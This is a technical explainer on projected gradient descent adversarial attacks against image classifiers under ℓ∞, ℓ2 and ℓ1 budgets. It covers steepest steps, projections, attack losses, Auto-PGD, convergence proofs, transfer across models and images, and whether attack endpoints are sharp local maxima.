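# Projected gradient descent attacks in ℓp balls: how endpoints are found, whether they are sharp optima, and how they transfer

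## The problem that the attack tries to solve

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers use it mostly on image classifiers, both to measure how easily a model fails and to train models that fail less often. A run of PGD changes an image's pixel values in many small steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. The endpoint of the run is the altered image at which it stops, or the change that produces that image. Some researchers describe endpoints as sharp peaks of the model's loss, and use this sharpness to explain why a change that works on one model or image often fails on another.

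### Classifier, loss and adversarial example

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns one score for each class. A colour image is a list of d numbers, three per pixel, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, are 32 × 32 pixels, so d is 3,072. The network's last step, the softmax function, turns the raw scores, or logits, into positive numbers that sum to one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat these numbers as probabilities and take the most probable class as the model's label.

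The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model f does on an image x whose correct class is y. It is L(f(x), y) = −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to y. The loss is zero when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training changes the model's weights to lower this loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. When used this way, it is called the attack loss.

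The attacker wants a wrong label but increases the loss instead, because the loss has a useful gradient and the label does not. If the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the label is right. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong label, and between the two values the label can be right or wrong. A perturbation may therefore be at a sharp local maximum of the loss even though every point around it is also misclassified.

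*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with a hardly perceptible change that makes a network misclassify it. Such changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% of the images right after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

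Szegedy and his co-authors looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. PGD addresses a different problem, in which the attacker fixes the size of the change beforehand and makes the loss as high as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

Here δ is the perturbation, the list of changes to the d pixel values. The norm ‖δ‖p measures its size, and the budget ε is the largest norm allowed. All perturbations within this budget form the ε-ball. The second condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range, since a white pixel cannot become whiter. The two problems have different kinds of solution because the smallest successful perturbation ends right at the boundary between two labels, whereas an attacker with a fixed budget continues past it for as long as the loss rises.

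No one can solve the fixed-budget problem exactly for a network of realistic size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing a model's exact robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, is NP-hard for ℓp balls even with a single-layer network. Attacks such as PGD search locally and give an upper bound on that share, because a successful perturbation may still exist elsewhere in the ball when an attack fails.

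### What each norm permits

Three norms dominate the literature, and each corresponds to a different sort of change in the picture.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every pixel value, but each by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale of an 8-bit image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, or Euclidean distance. It limits the overall size of the perturbation but lets the attacker spread it across the image or concentrate it in one region. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. It suits perturbations that change a few pixels a lot, and *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) describes the resulting changes as very sparse, leaving most of the image unchanged.

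The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255 under ℓ∞. Croce and colleagues adopted these values for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models trained to resist attack. Budgets vary more under ℓ1. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein use 12, while *MoCo-EA* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on joining PGD endpoints by curves, uses 10. On ImageNet, *MoCo-EA* uses 2 under ℓ2 and 75 under ℓ1. The numbers are not comparable across norms.

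| Norm | Budget on CIFAR-10 | Spread evenly over all 3,072 values | Concentrated as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | each value changes by 8/255 | no value can exceed 8/255 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | each value changes by about 2.3/255 | one value changes by half its range |
| ℓ1 | 12 | each value changes by about 1/255 | twelve values change by their whole range |

A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget everywhere has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96, far outside the other two balls. The valid pixel range matters most under ℓ1. A budget of 12 alone would let a single value change by 12, but the pixel range limits any change to 1. Croce and Hein therefore treat the intersection of the ball and the pixel range as the true search space.

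Researchers choose these budgets so that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball, and a person would still call the picture a cat. This choice is a convention, and Carlini and Wagner say that no such distance measures human perception perfectly. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient. Models do not yet meet even this limited standard. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the 186 robust models on four RobustBench tracks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images, but 75.28% under a standard battery of attacks.

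### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label and maximises L(f(x + δ), y), as above. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to output a chosen class t and usually minimises L(f(x + δ), t). This is the same as maximising −L(f(x + δ), t), so in both cases the endpoint is a high point of an attack loss.

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, and how much harder depends on the target class. Making a classifier label a picture of a cat "tiger" is easier than making it label the picture "fire engine". Carlini and Wagner therefore distinguish between a target class drawn at random, the easiest wrong class to reach and the hardest. Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are not directly comparable.

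### One step: the fast gradient sign method

PGD has a simpler predecessor, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived for the ℓ∞ norm. Let g be the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the image: one slope for each pixel value, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change to that value. Near x the loss is approximately L(f(x), y) + g·δ, and g·δ is a sum with one term for each pixel value. Every term is largest when the change has the same sign as the slope and the full size ε. The best perturbation under this approximation is

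δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted gain in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. One gradient computation is enough.

The method works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a linear unit has n weights with an average magnitude of m. Changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, this is about 96m. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift the output by less than 2m if the weights have similar magnitudes, because most of the contributions cancel.

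For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the approximation gives the true optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Against a deeper network at the same budget on all ten digits, the error was 89.4%. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves through the ball, so a direction that is best at the start may be a poor one halfway. PGD replaces the single long step with many short ones, recomputes the gradient each time and returns to the ε-ball whenever a step leaves it. (The "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss; from the attacker's side the method climbs.)

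Adversarial training, a method for training networks, contains the same maximisation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates it as a min-max problem. The goal is to find the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest value of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all allowed δ. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the perturbed images that the attack returns.

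### Surrogate and target

Everything so far assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access. Some black-box attackers query the model and learn from its scores or labels. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they do have, without querying the target, the model they want to fool. They then present the perturbed image to the target.

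In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common conditions. They measured the attack success rate, the share of perturbed images that a model misclassifies. They used 1,000 ImageNet-type images, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate. The attacks included FGSM and its iterated form, which is PGD started from the clean image.

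| Model attacked | FGSM, one step | Iterated FGSM, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 11.9% | 7.5% |

Nine further steps doubled the success rate on the surrogate and cut it by a third to a half on these three targets. This pattern makes sharp endpoints an appealing explanation, because the longer search seems to find something peculiar to the surrogate. However, the comparison does not isolate sharpness, because the iterated perturbations were probably smaller overall. Each of the ten steps had a size of 1.6/255, so a pixel value could change by the full 16/255 only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction, whereas FGSM uses the whole budget in one step wherever the pixel range allows. Some of the loss in transfer may come from this difference in size.

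The budget also affects what a transfer rate means. The usual 16/255 is four times the ImageNet budget on RobustBench. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mainly uses untargeted attacks at 4/255 and warns that a permissive protocol can overstate transfer. It also tests only images that every surrogate and target classifies correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

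### Two meanings of "transfer"

Researchers use "transfer" in two senses. In transfer across models, a perturbation made on the surrogate also fools the target on the same image. In transfer across images, a perturbation made for one image also fools the same model when the attacker adds it to other images.

Szegedy and colleagues gave the first evidence that adversarial examples transfer across models. They computed examples on a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a network with two layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of them. The rate was 6.6% in the opposite direction. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either set of adversarial changes, fooled neither network. Transfer was therefore partial and depended on which network served as the surrogate.

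*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) is the classic demonstration that a single perturbation can fool a network on most images. The researchers built the perturbation by going through 10,000 training images in turn. Whenever the current perturbation failed on an image, they added the smallest extra change that moved that image across the decision boundary, then brought the sum back within the budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, the perturbation computed for the network VGG-19 changed that network's label on 77.8% of validation images, none of which were used to build it. On five other networks, it changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call such perturbations "doubly universal" because they carry over to new images and new networks.

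These rates don't predict how well a PGD endpoint will work on other images, because a universal perturbation is computed from thousands of images and a PGD endpoint from only one. Transfer to other networks also doesn't guarantee transfer to other images, or vice versa. A perturbation could exploit a weakness that many networks share but that depends on the content of one photograph, or a weakness of one network that appears on nearly every photograph.

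### The claim about sharp endpoints

Kim and colleagues write that PGD, because it optimises one perturbation for one image, tends to converge to "sharp, highly localized adversarial maxima with limited transferability". For this they cite the 2022 work of Qin and colleagues on reverse adversarial perturbation, an attack that seeks flatter regions of the loss in order to fool other models. Kim and colleagues' own experiments, however, measure success on unseen images with the classifier unchanged. Evidence that sharpness is linked to transfer across models does not automatically show that it is linked to transfer across images.

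Their position combines four assertions, any of which could fail while the others hold:

1. PGD endpoints are local optima: no small move within the ε-ball raises the attack loss.
2. These optima are sharp, in that the loss falls quickly when the perturbed input moves slightly.
3. Sharpness impairs transfer, so that a flatter maximum of similar height would fool more models or work on more images.
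4. Points on a suitable path between two endpoints transfer better than the endpoints themselves.

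## How PGD computes an endpoint under each norm

A run of PGD repeats one short loop. The attacker supplies the image x, its correct class y, the budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T. The run then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ from the ε-ball.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the attack loss at x + δ with respect to the pixel values.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction s(g) that raises the loss fastest. The result is u = δ + α·s(g).
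4. Project u onto the ε-ball: if u lies outside, replace it with the nearest point of the ball.
5. Clip the pixel values of x + u to the range from 0 to 1. The change that remains is the new δ.
6. Go back to line 2 until the run has taken T steps.
7. Output the last δ, or the δ with the highest loss so far.

Only lines 1, 3 and 4 depend on the norm.

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) splits well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and finds that only the random start distinguishes PGD from iterated FGSM. Under ℓ∞, the random start changes each pixel value independently by an amount between −ε and ε, once per run. This is meant to keep the search from getting stuck at a poor local maximum near the clean image. Under ℓ2, a uniformly drawn start usually lies very close to the surface of the ball, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional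 ball is there. For a CIFAR-10 image, more than half of these starts have a norm above 0.9997ε. Such a start uses almost all of the allowed distance in a direction that hardly affects the loss, and the projection takes effect almost at once.

Line 2 requires one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its slope for every pixel value. The standard attack runs for all T steps, even if the label flips early, because the aim is a high loss and not just a wrong label. The choice in line 7 matters because a step can overshoot and leave the last δ with a lower loss than an earlier one.

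### The steepest step

Close to the current perturbation, a small step s changes the loss by about g·s, where g is the gradient of the loss. The steepest step maximises g·s among all steps with ‖s‖p ≤ α. By Hölder's inequality, the maximum is α‖g‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ‖·‖q is the dual norm of ‖·‖p. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

Under ℓ∞, the steepest step is the FGSM step with α in place of ε: s = α·sign(g), which gains α‖g‖1.

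Under ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·s ≤ ‖g‖2‖s‖2, with equality when s points along g, so the step is s = α·g/‖g‖2 and the gain is α‖g‖2.

Under ℓ1, all pixel values share one budget, and a unit of it gains most where the slope is steepest. On the linear approximation, the best step therefore changes only the coordinate j with the largest |g_j|, by α·sign(g_j), and gains α·max|g_i|. Changing one value at a time is slow on an image with thousands of them, so practical ℓ1 attacks change the k values with the largest slopes by α/k each. This gains α times the average of the k largest slopes, which is less than the best step would gain.

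Each of these steps depends only on the direction of the gradient, not on its length. Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign for this reason, since it makes the step size simpler to choose.

### A worked example

Take an image with three pixel values, all at 0.5, so that the pixel limits play no part. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the best wrong class, and the label flips when it falls below zero. Suppose the model is linear and its margin is

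m(δ) = 0.65 + 2δ₁ − 3δ₂ + 6δ₃.

The weights are (2, −3, 6), and the attacker's budget is ε = 0.1. The attacker moves against the weights to lower the margin, which can drop by at most ε times the weights' dual norm.

| Norm | Best perturbation | Dual norm of the weights | Drop | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 | 1.1 | −0.45 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.029, 0.043, −0.086) | √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
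| ℓ1 | (0, 0, −0.1) | largest of 2, 3, 6 = 6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The label flips under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but not under ℓ1. At equal ε, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, so the margin drops most under ℓ∞ and least under ℓ1. The smallest budget that brings the margin to zero is 0.65 divided by the dual norm: about 0.059 under ℓ∞, 0.093 under ℓ2 and 0.108 under ℓ1.

### Projecting back onto the ball

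Under ℓ∞, PGD finds the point of the ball nearest to u by clipping each entry of u to the range from −ε to ε. Under ℓ2, it multiplies the whole vector by ε/‖u‖2 if ‖u‖2 exceeds ε.

The ℓ1 projection takes more work. Minimising the squared distance to u subject to Σ|z_i| ≤ ε gives

z_i = sign(u_i) · max(|u_i| − θ, 0).

Every entry moves towards zero by the same amount θ, and entries smaller than θ in absolute value become zero. θ must make the resulting absolute values add up to ε. To find it, the algorithm sorts the original absolute values from largest to smallest as a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … and computes θ_k = (a₁ + … + a_k − ε)/k for each k. The right θ is the θ_k for the largest k at which a_k is greater than θ_k. Sorting takes time proportional to d log d. *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions* (Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2008) also gives a method that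 takes only time proportional to d on average.

The next table shows one PGD step in the linear example, with a different starting point for each norm. The attack loss is −m, so its gradient is (−2, 3, −6). The step sizes are ε/4, ε/5 and ε/10.

| Norm, step size | Start | After the step | After projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.025 | (0.060, 0.090, 0.020) | (0.035, 0.115, −0.005) | (0.035, 0.100, −0.005) | 0.62 → 0.39 |
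| ℓ2, 0.02 | (0.060, 0, −0.080) | (0.054, 0.009, −0.097) | (0.049, 0.008, −0.087) | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| ℓ1, 0.01 | (0.002, 0.050, −0.048) | (0.002, 0.050, −0.058) | (0, 0.046, −0.054) | 0.22 → 0.19 |

In the ℓ1 row, the absolute values after the step add up to 0.110, which is 0.010 too much. The projection sets the smallest entry to zero, which removes 0.002, and shrinks the other two by 0.004 each to remove the remaining 0.008. An equal split would take 0.0033 from each entry, more than the 0.002 in the smallest.

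If the ℓ∞ run continues, the label flips at the third step. After seven steps the perturbation reaches the corner (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Every further step leaves the ball, and the projection returns the perturbation to the same corner.

Euclidean projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so a projected ℓ2 step is at most α long. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses this fact to bound how much one step can raise the loss. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, a normalised ℓ2 step raises the loss by at most α‖g‖2 + Mα²/2. For the ℓ2 row above, M is zero and the bound is 0.02 × 7 = 0.14. The actual increase was about 0.09 because the projection removed the rest. The bound does not guarantee that the loss rises at all.

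### Why ℓ1 needs special care with pixel limits

Under ℓ∞, projection and clipping can be done in either order, because the ball and the pixel range both limit each value separately. Clipping to both gives the nearest allowed point, as Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. Under ℓ2 and ℓ1, projecting and then clipping gives an allowed point, but not always the nearest one. This matters most under ℓ1, because its budgets are large.

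Suppose two pixel values are 0.9 and 0.2, the ℓ1 budget is 0.8, and a step has raised both by 0.8. Projection onto the ℓ1 ball subtracts 0.4 from each change, leaving (0.4, 0.4). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum value of 1, so clipping reduces the changes to (0.1, 0.4) and leaves 0.3 of the budget unused. The exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the valid pixel range subtracts only 0.1 from each change and caps the first at 0.1, which gives (0.1, 0.7) and uses the whole budget.

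In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein prove that project-then-clip never uses more of the budget than the exact projection, and that under fairly weak conditions it uses strictly less. When it does, the attack can't reach parts of the allowed set. The exact projection takes time proportional to only d log d. They ran several ℓ1 attacks for 100 iterations on two CIFAR-10 models, once with each projection, and the exact one gave a higher loss and lower robust accuracy in almost all cases.

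The pixel limits also change the steepest step. The best perturbation moves the value with the steepest slope as far as the pixel range allows, then the next steepest, until the ℓ1 budget runs out, whereas without the limits the whole budget would go to one value. If pixel values are uniformly random, each has room to change by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 covers about 24 values. Croce and Hein's exact calculation gives slightly more. Their result partly justifies the older practice of changing k values per step, although the best k depends on the image and the gradient.

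### Which loss to climb

Cross-entropy is the usual attack loss, but its gradient can vanish. Write z_i for the logit of class i and p_i for its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is nearly 0. Normalising the step makes up for a small gradient, but not for one that the computer has rounded to zero, because the sign of zero is zero and the pixel value doesn't change.

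Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They divided the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change its predicted labels, and ran 100 steps of ℓ∞ PGD each time. Without rescaling, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and the attack failed. Rescaling alone made PGD far more effective, so the model had looked robust because its logits were large.

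Two other losses avoid the softmax. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. The difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced, divides this quantity by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.14, the Carlini–Wagner loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −0.5. If all logits grow tenfold, the cross-entropy falls to about 0.000000002 and the Carlini–Wagner loss to −20, while the DLR loss remains −0.5. The height of a maximum is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the loss and the scale of the logits.

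### Step size and number of steps

A fixed sign step cannot settle on a maximum inside the ball. Suppose the loss for one pixel value peaks at a change of 0.013, the search starts at zero and the step is 0.01. The change goes to 0.01, then 0.02, then back to 0.01, and keeps alternating between these two values. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain the problem in *The Power of Decaying Steps* by writing the sign of a slope as the slope divided by its absolute value. A sign step of size α is then an ordinary gradient step of size α/|g_i|, where g_i is the slope. As the search approaches a maximum, g_i tends to zero and the effective step size grows without limit, although convergence proofs usually require it to shrink. A pixel value whose best setting lies at the edge of the ball does not have this problem, because the projection holds it there.

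Small steps can also keep a run from reaching the far side of the ball. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against 7 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, so a pixel's perturbation that starts at −8/255 can reach only +6/255. Their larger adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 50.0% against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20, and the longer reach may account for part of the difference. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, and increasing the number of steps to 100 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%.

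More iterations do not always help. In Croce and Hein's comparisons of up to 1,000 iterations, the loss with a fixed step size stopped rising after a few iterations unless the step size was extremely small, and extremely small step sizes did not lead to a higher final loss. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user has to choose only the number of iterations. The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the ball. Each update also keeps part of the previous movement. If z is the point that an ordinary projected step would reach from δ_t, the next perturbation is the projection of

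δ_t + 0.75(z − δ_t) + 0.25(δ_t − δ_{t−1}).

At set checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early stretches are long and the later ones short. The step size halves if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

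After halving the step size, the algorithm restarts from the best point found so far. The early, large steps explore the ball, and the later, smaller steps refine the best candidate. The algorithm returns the highest-loss perturbation found at any step of the run.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. The version with momentum and a step size of ε/4 was most often the strongest of the six. The table gives average robust accuracy, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

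| Attack loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Switching to Auto-PGD lowered the average by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by four or more. The fixed-step versions beat Auto-PGD mainly on models with unreliable gradients, where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. For models trained against ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

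The ℓ1 version from *Mind the Box* also adjusts how many pixel values it changes at each step. It begins with a fifth of them, about 614 on CIFAR-10, and changes fewer as the best perturbation becomes sparser. The step size starts at ε and can fall to ε/10. The highest losses probably lie on thin faces of the ℓ1 ball, which a search inside the ball finds slowly, so Croce and Hein add a variant that begins in larger balls. It runs 30% of its iterations with radius 3ε, 30% with 2ε and 40% with ε, projecting onto the smaller ball each time the radius shrinks.

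### What the convergence proofs cover

Auto-PGD is a heuristic, and proofs of convergence need further assumptions. Shrinking the step does not guarantee convergence if the update uses only the signs of the slopes. Consider the attack loss −½|δ₁ + δ₂| − |δ₁ − δ₂|, which is concave and has its maximum of 0 at the origin. Away from its creases, the two slopes always have opposite signs, so a sign step raises one value by exactly as much as it lowers the other, and the sum δ₁ + δ₂ never changes. A search that starts at (0.06, 0.02) can therefore do no better than (0.04, 0.04), where the loss is −0.04, whatever its step sizes. An update that also uses the size of each slope can get closer to the maximum, because it moves the two values by different amounts. Sign steps can converge if the loss is smooth, but this example has creases, as do networks built from the common ReLU units.

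Tao and colleagues (2025) group PGD with methods that divide each slope by a measure of its size. PGD divides by the absolute value of the current slope, which leaves only the sign. Dividing instead by the root mean square of all the slopes so far gives AdaGrad, a standard optimiser.

They apply the same idea to MI-FGSM, an attack that replaces the current gradient with a running sum, or momentum:

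m_{t+1} = μ·m_t + g_t/‖g_t‖1.

MI-FGSM then steps along the sign of m. The new attack, AdaMI, divides m by the square root of a running average of m². The paper proves that the gap to the maximum shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T if the loss is concave with bounded gradients, the steps shrink like 1/√t, and the momentum weight μ fades over time. In the paper's experiments, AdaMI raised the loss faster than MI-FGSM.

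The 2026 paper by Tao and colleagues reaches the same rate with a different rule. Each pixel value has its own multiplier, which at each step is set to the smaller of 1/|m_i| and its previous value, so it never increases. The attack multiplies the momentum by this multiplier and by a step size that shrinks like 1/√t.

Both theorems concern the average of all the perturbations in a run, but the algorithms return the last one. The theorems also assume that the loss is concave throughout the ball. The two papers argue that this is reasonable because the ball is small and a successful attack raises the loss, but a successful attack would also raise a linear or convex loss. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many points, they found separate local maxima with lower loss between them, which a concave function cannot have. The proofs remove a known defect of sign updates, but they do not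 show that the endpoint on a real network is a maximum.

Better convergence need not improve transfer either. The 2026 paper reports that iterated FGSM, run on ResNet-50, fooled Inception-v3 on 37.1% of images after 2 steps but only 15.5% after 20. Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to overshooting and oscillation. However, each step had size ε/T, so the longer run may also have produced smaller perturbations, as in the comparison between one-step and iterated FGSM. Adapting the step size made almost no difference in the 2025 paper's tests with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, where Auto-PGD fooled Inception-v3 on 20.8% of images and iterated FGSM on 20.6%.

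### A concrete configuration

Kim and colleagues generate the endpoints for their path experiments by running 40 fixed-size PGD steps on the cross-entropy loss. They use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet.

| Norm | Step size | CIFAR-10 budget and step | ImageNet budget and step | Total length of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε/4 | 8/255 and 2/255 | 4/255 and 1/255 | 10ε |
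| ℓ2 | ε/5 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 2 and 0.4 | 8ε |
| ℓ1 | ε/10 | 10 and 1 | 75 and 7.5 | 4ε |

The ball is 2ε wide, so every run has enough steps to cross it at least twice. Under ℓ1, the fixed step is large compared with the range of a pixel value. A CIFAR-10 step of 1 equals that whole range, and an ImageNet step of 7.5 must be spread over at least eight values.

To get two endpoints for one image, Kim and colleagues run PGD twice from different random starts, and they describe the results as two distinct local optima. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, PGD changes pixel values in steps of 2/255, so a value whose best setting lies inside the ball can keep jumping back and forth across that setting. The last iterate may then miss the best setting by up to a quarter of the budget.

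## What kind of optimum an endpoint is

Most endpoints lie on the surface of the ε-ball. Such an endpoint can be a local maximum even if the loss keeps rising outside the ball, because the attack can only choose points within the ball.

### Maxima on the surface

Without a budget, a smooth loss can have a maximum only where its gradient is zero, since otherwise a short step along the gradient would raise it. On the surface of the ball, the gradient may be large as long as it points outward, because the projection undoes the step. The condition for such a point is that no move within the ball has a positive slope: g·(δ′ − δ) ≤ 0 for every δ′ in the ball, where g is the gradient at δ. Apart from the case of a zero gradient, the condition looks different under each norm:

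- Under ℓ∞, every pixel value with a non-zero slope has changed by the full ε in its uphill direction. A value that has changed by less has a slope of zero.
- Under ℓ2, δ has norm ε and points in the same direction as the gradient.
- Under ℓ1, δ uses the whole budget, and only on values whose slopes tie for the steepest.

In the linear example with weights (2, −3, 6), the gradient of the attack loss is (−2, 3, −6) everywhere, so it is never zero and the loss has no peak. The ℓ∞ solution (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) is a maximum only within the ball, because each coordinate has moved the full 0.1 allowed in the direction that raises the loss. A larger budget would raise the loss further.

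For a smooth loss, an ℓ∞ corner where every slope g_i is non-zero and points outward is a local maximum whatever the curvature. Any allowed move h from the corner goes against the slopes and lowers the loss by about Σ|g_i||h_i|. Curvature adds only terms of order h², which are too small to matter close to the corner.

The ℓ2 ball has no corners, so the loss's curvature matters. Moving sideways by distance s along the ball's surface moves the perturbation inward by about s²/(2ε), which lowers the loss by about ‖g‖2·s²/(2ε). A point where the gradient and δ are aligned is a local maximum if the loss's upward curvature is less than ‖g‖2/ε in every sideways direction. In the linear example, this threshold is 7/0.1 = 70. The threshold grows as the ball shrinks, which is one reason small balls have simpler loss landscapes.

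### The first-order gap

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, turned the condition into a number that an attacker can compute at any step. Their first-order gap is the largest gain that the current gradient predicts for any move within the ball. For ℓ∞ it is

gap(δ) = max over δ′ of ⟨δ′ − δ, ∇L⟩ = ε‖∇L‖1 − ⟨δ, ∇L⟩.

The first term is the largest inner product with this gradient that any perturbation in the ball can achieve, and the second is the inner product that δ achieves. For other norms, the dual norm replaces ‖·‖1. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the condition for a constrained maximum holds.

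For a linear model, the gap equals how much the loss can still increase within the ball. At the ℓ∞ solution of the linear example, the first term is 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 and the second is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the gap is zero. In the worked ℓ∞ step of the previous section, the gap fell from 1.07 at the starting point, (0.060, 0.090, 0.020), to 0.84 after the step.

The ℓ∞ gap is a sum over pixel values, Σ|g_i|(ε − δ_i·sign(g_i)). No term can be negative, so the gap is zero only if each value either has zero slope or is at its uphill limit. Wang and colleagues name the two extremes, a zero gradient and a corner. An endpoint can also combine them, with some values at their limits and the rest having zero slope.

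If the loss is concave in the ball, the gap is an upper bound on the remaining gain, though it can be loose. Without concavity, it isn't a bound, since a much higher maximum may exist elsewhere in the ball. The formula also ignores the pixel limits. A black pixel with a negative slope adds to the gap even though it can't become any darker, so on MNIST, where most of the image is black, the formula can overstate the remaining gain.

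Wang and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer network trained against ten-step PGD at 8/255. They sorted test endpoints into 20 groups by gap, from 0 to 0.1, and found higher loss and lower accuracy in the groups with smaller gaps. On 20 individual images, the gap fell steadily towards zero as PGD ran, while the losses levelled off at widely different values.

Convergence was worse on the perturbed images used late in training. After 100 of 120 epochs, fewer than 30% of the gaps were between 0 and 0.1. On the linear approximation, the loss at most of these ten-step endpoints could still have risen by more than 0.1. The gaps were much smaller early in training, so adversarial training seems to make the attacker's problem harder to solve as well as lowering the loss the attacker can reach.

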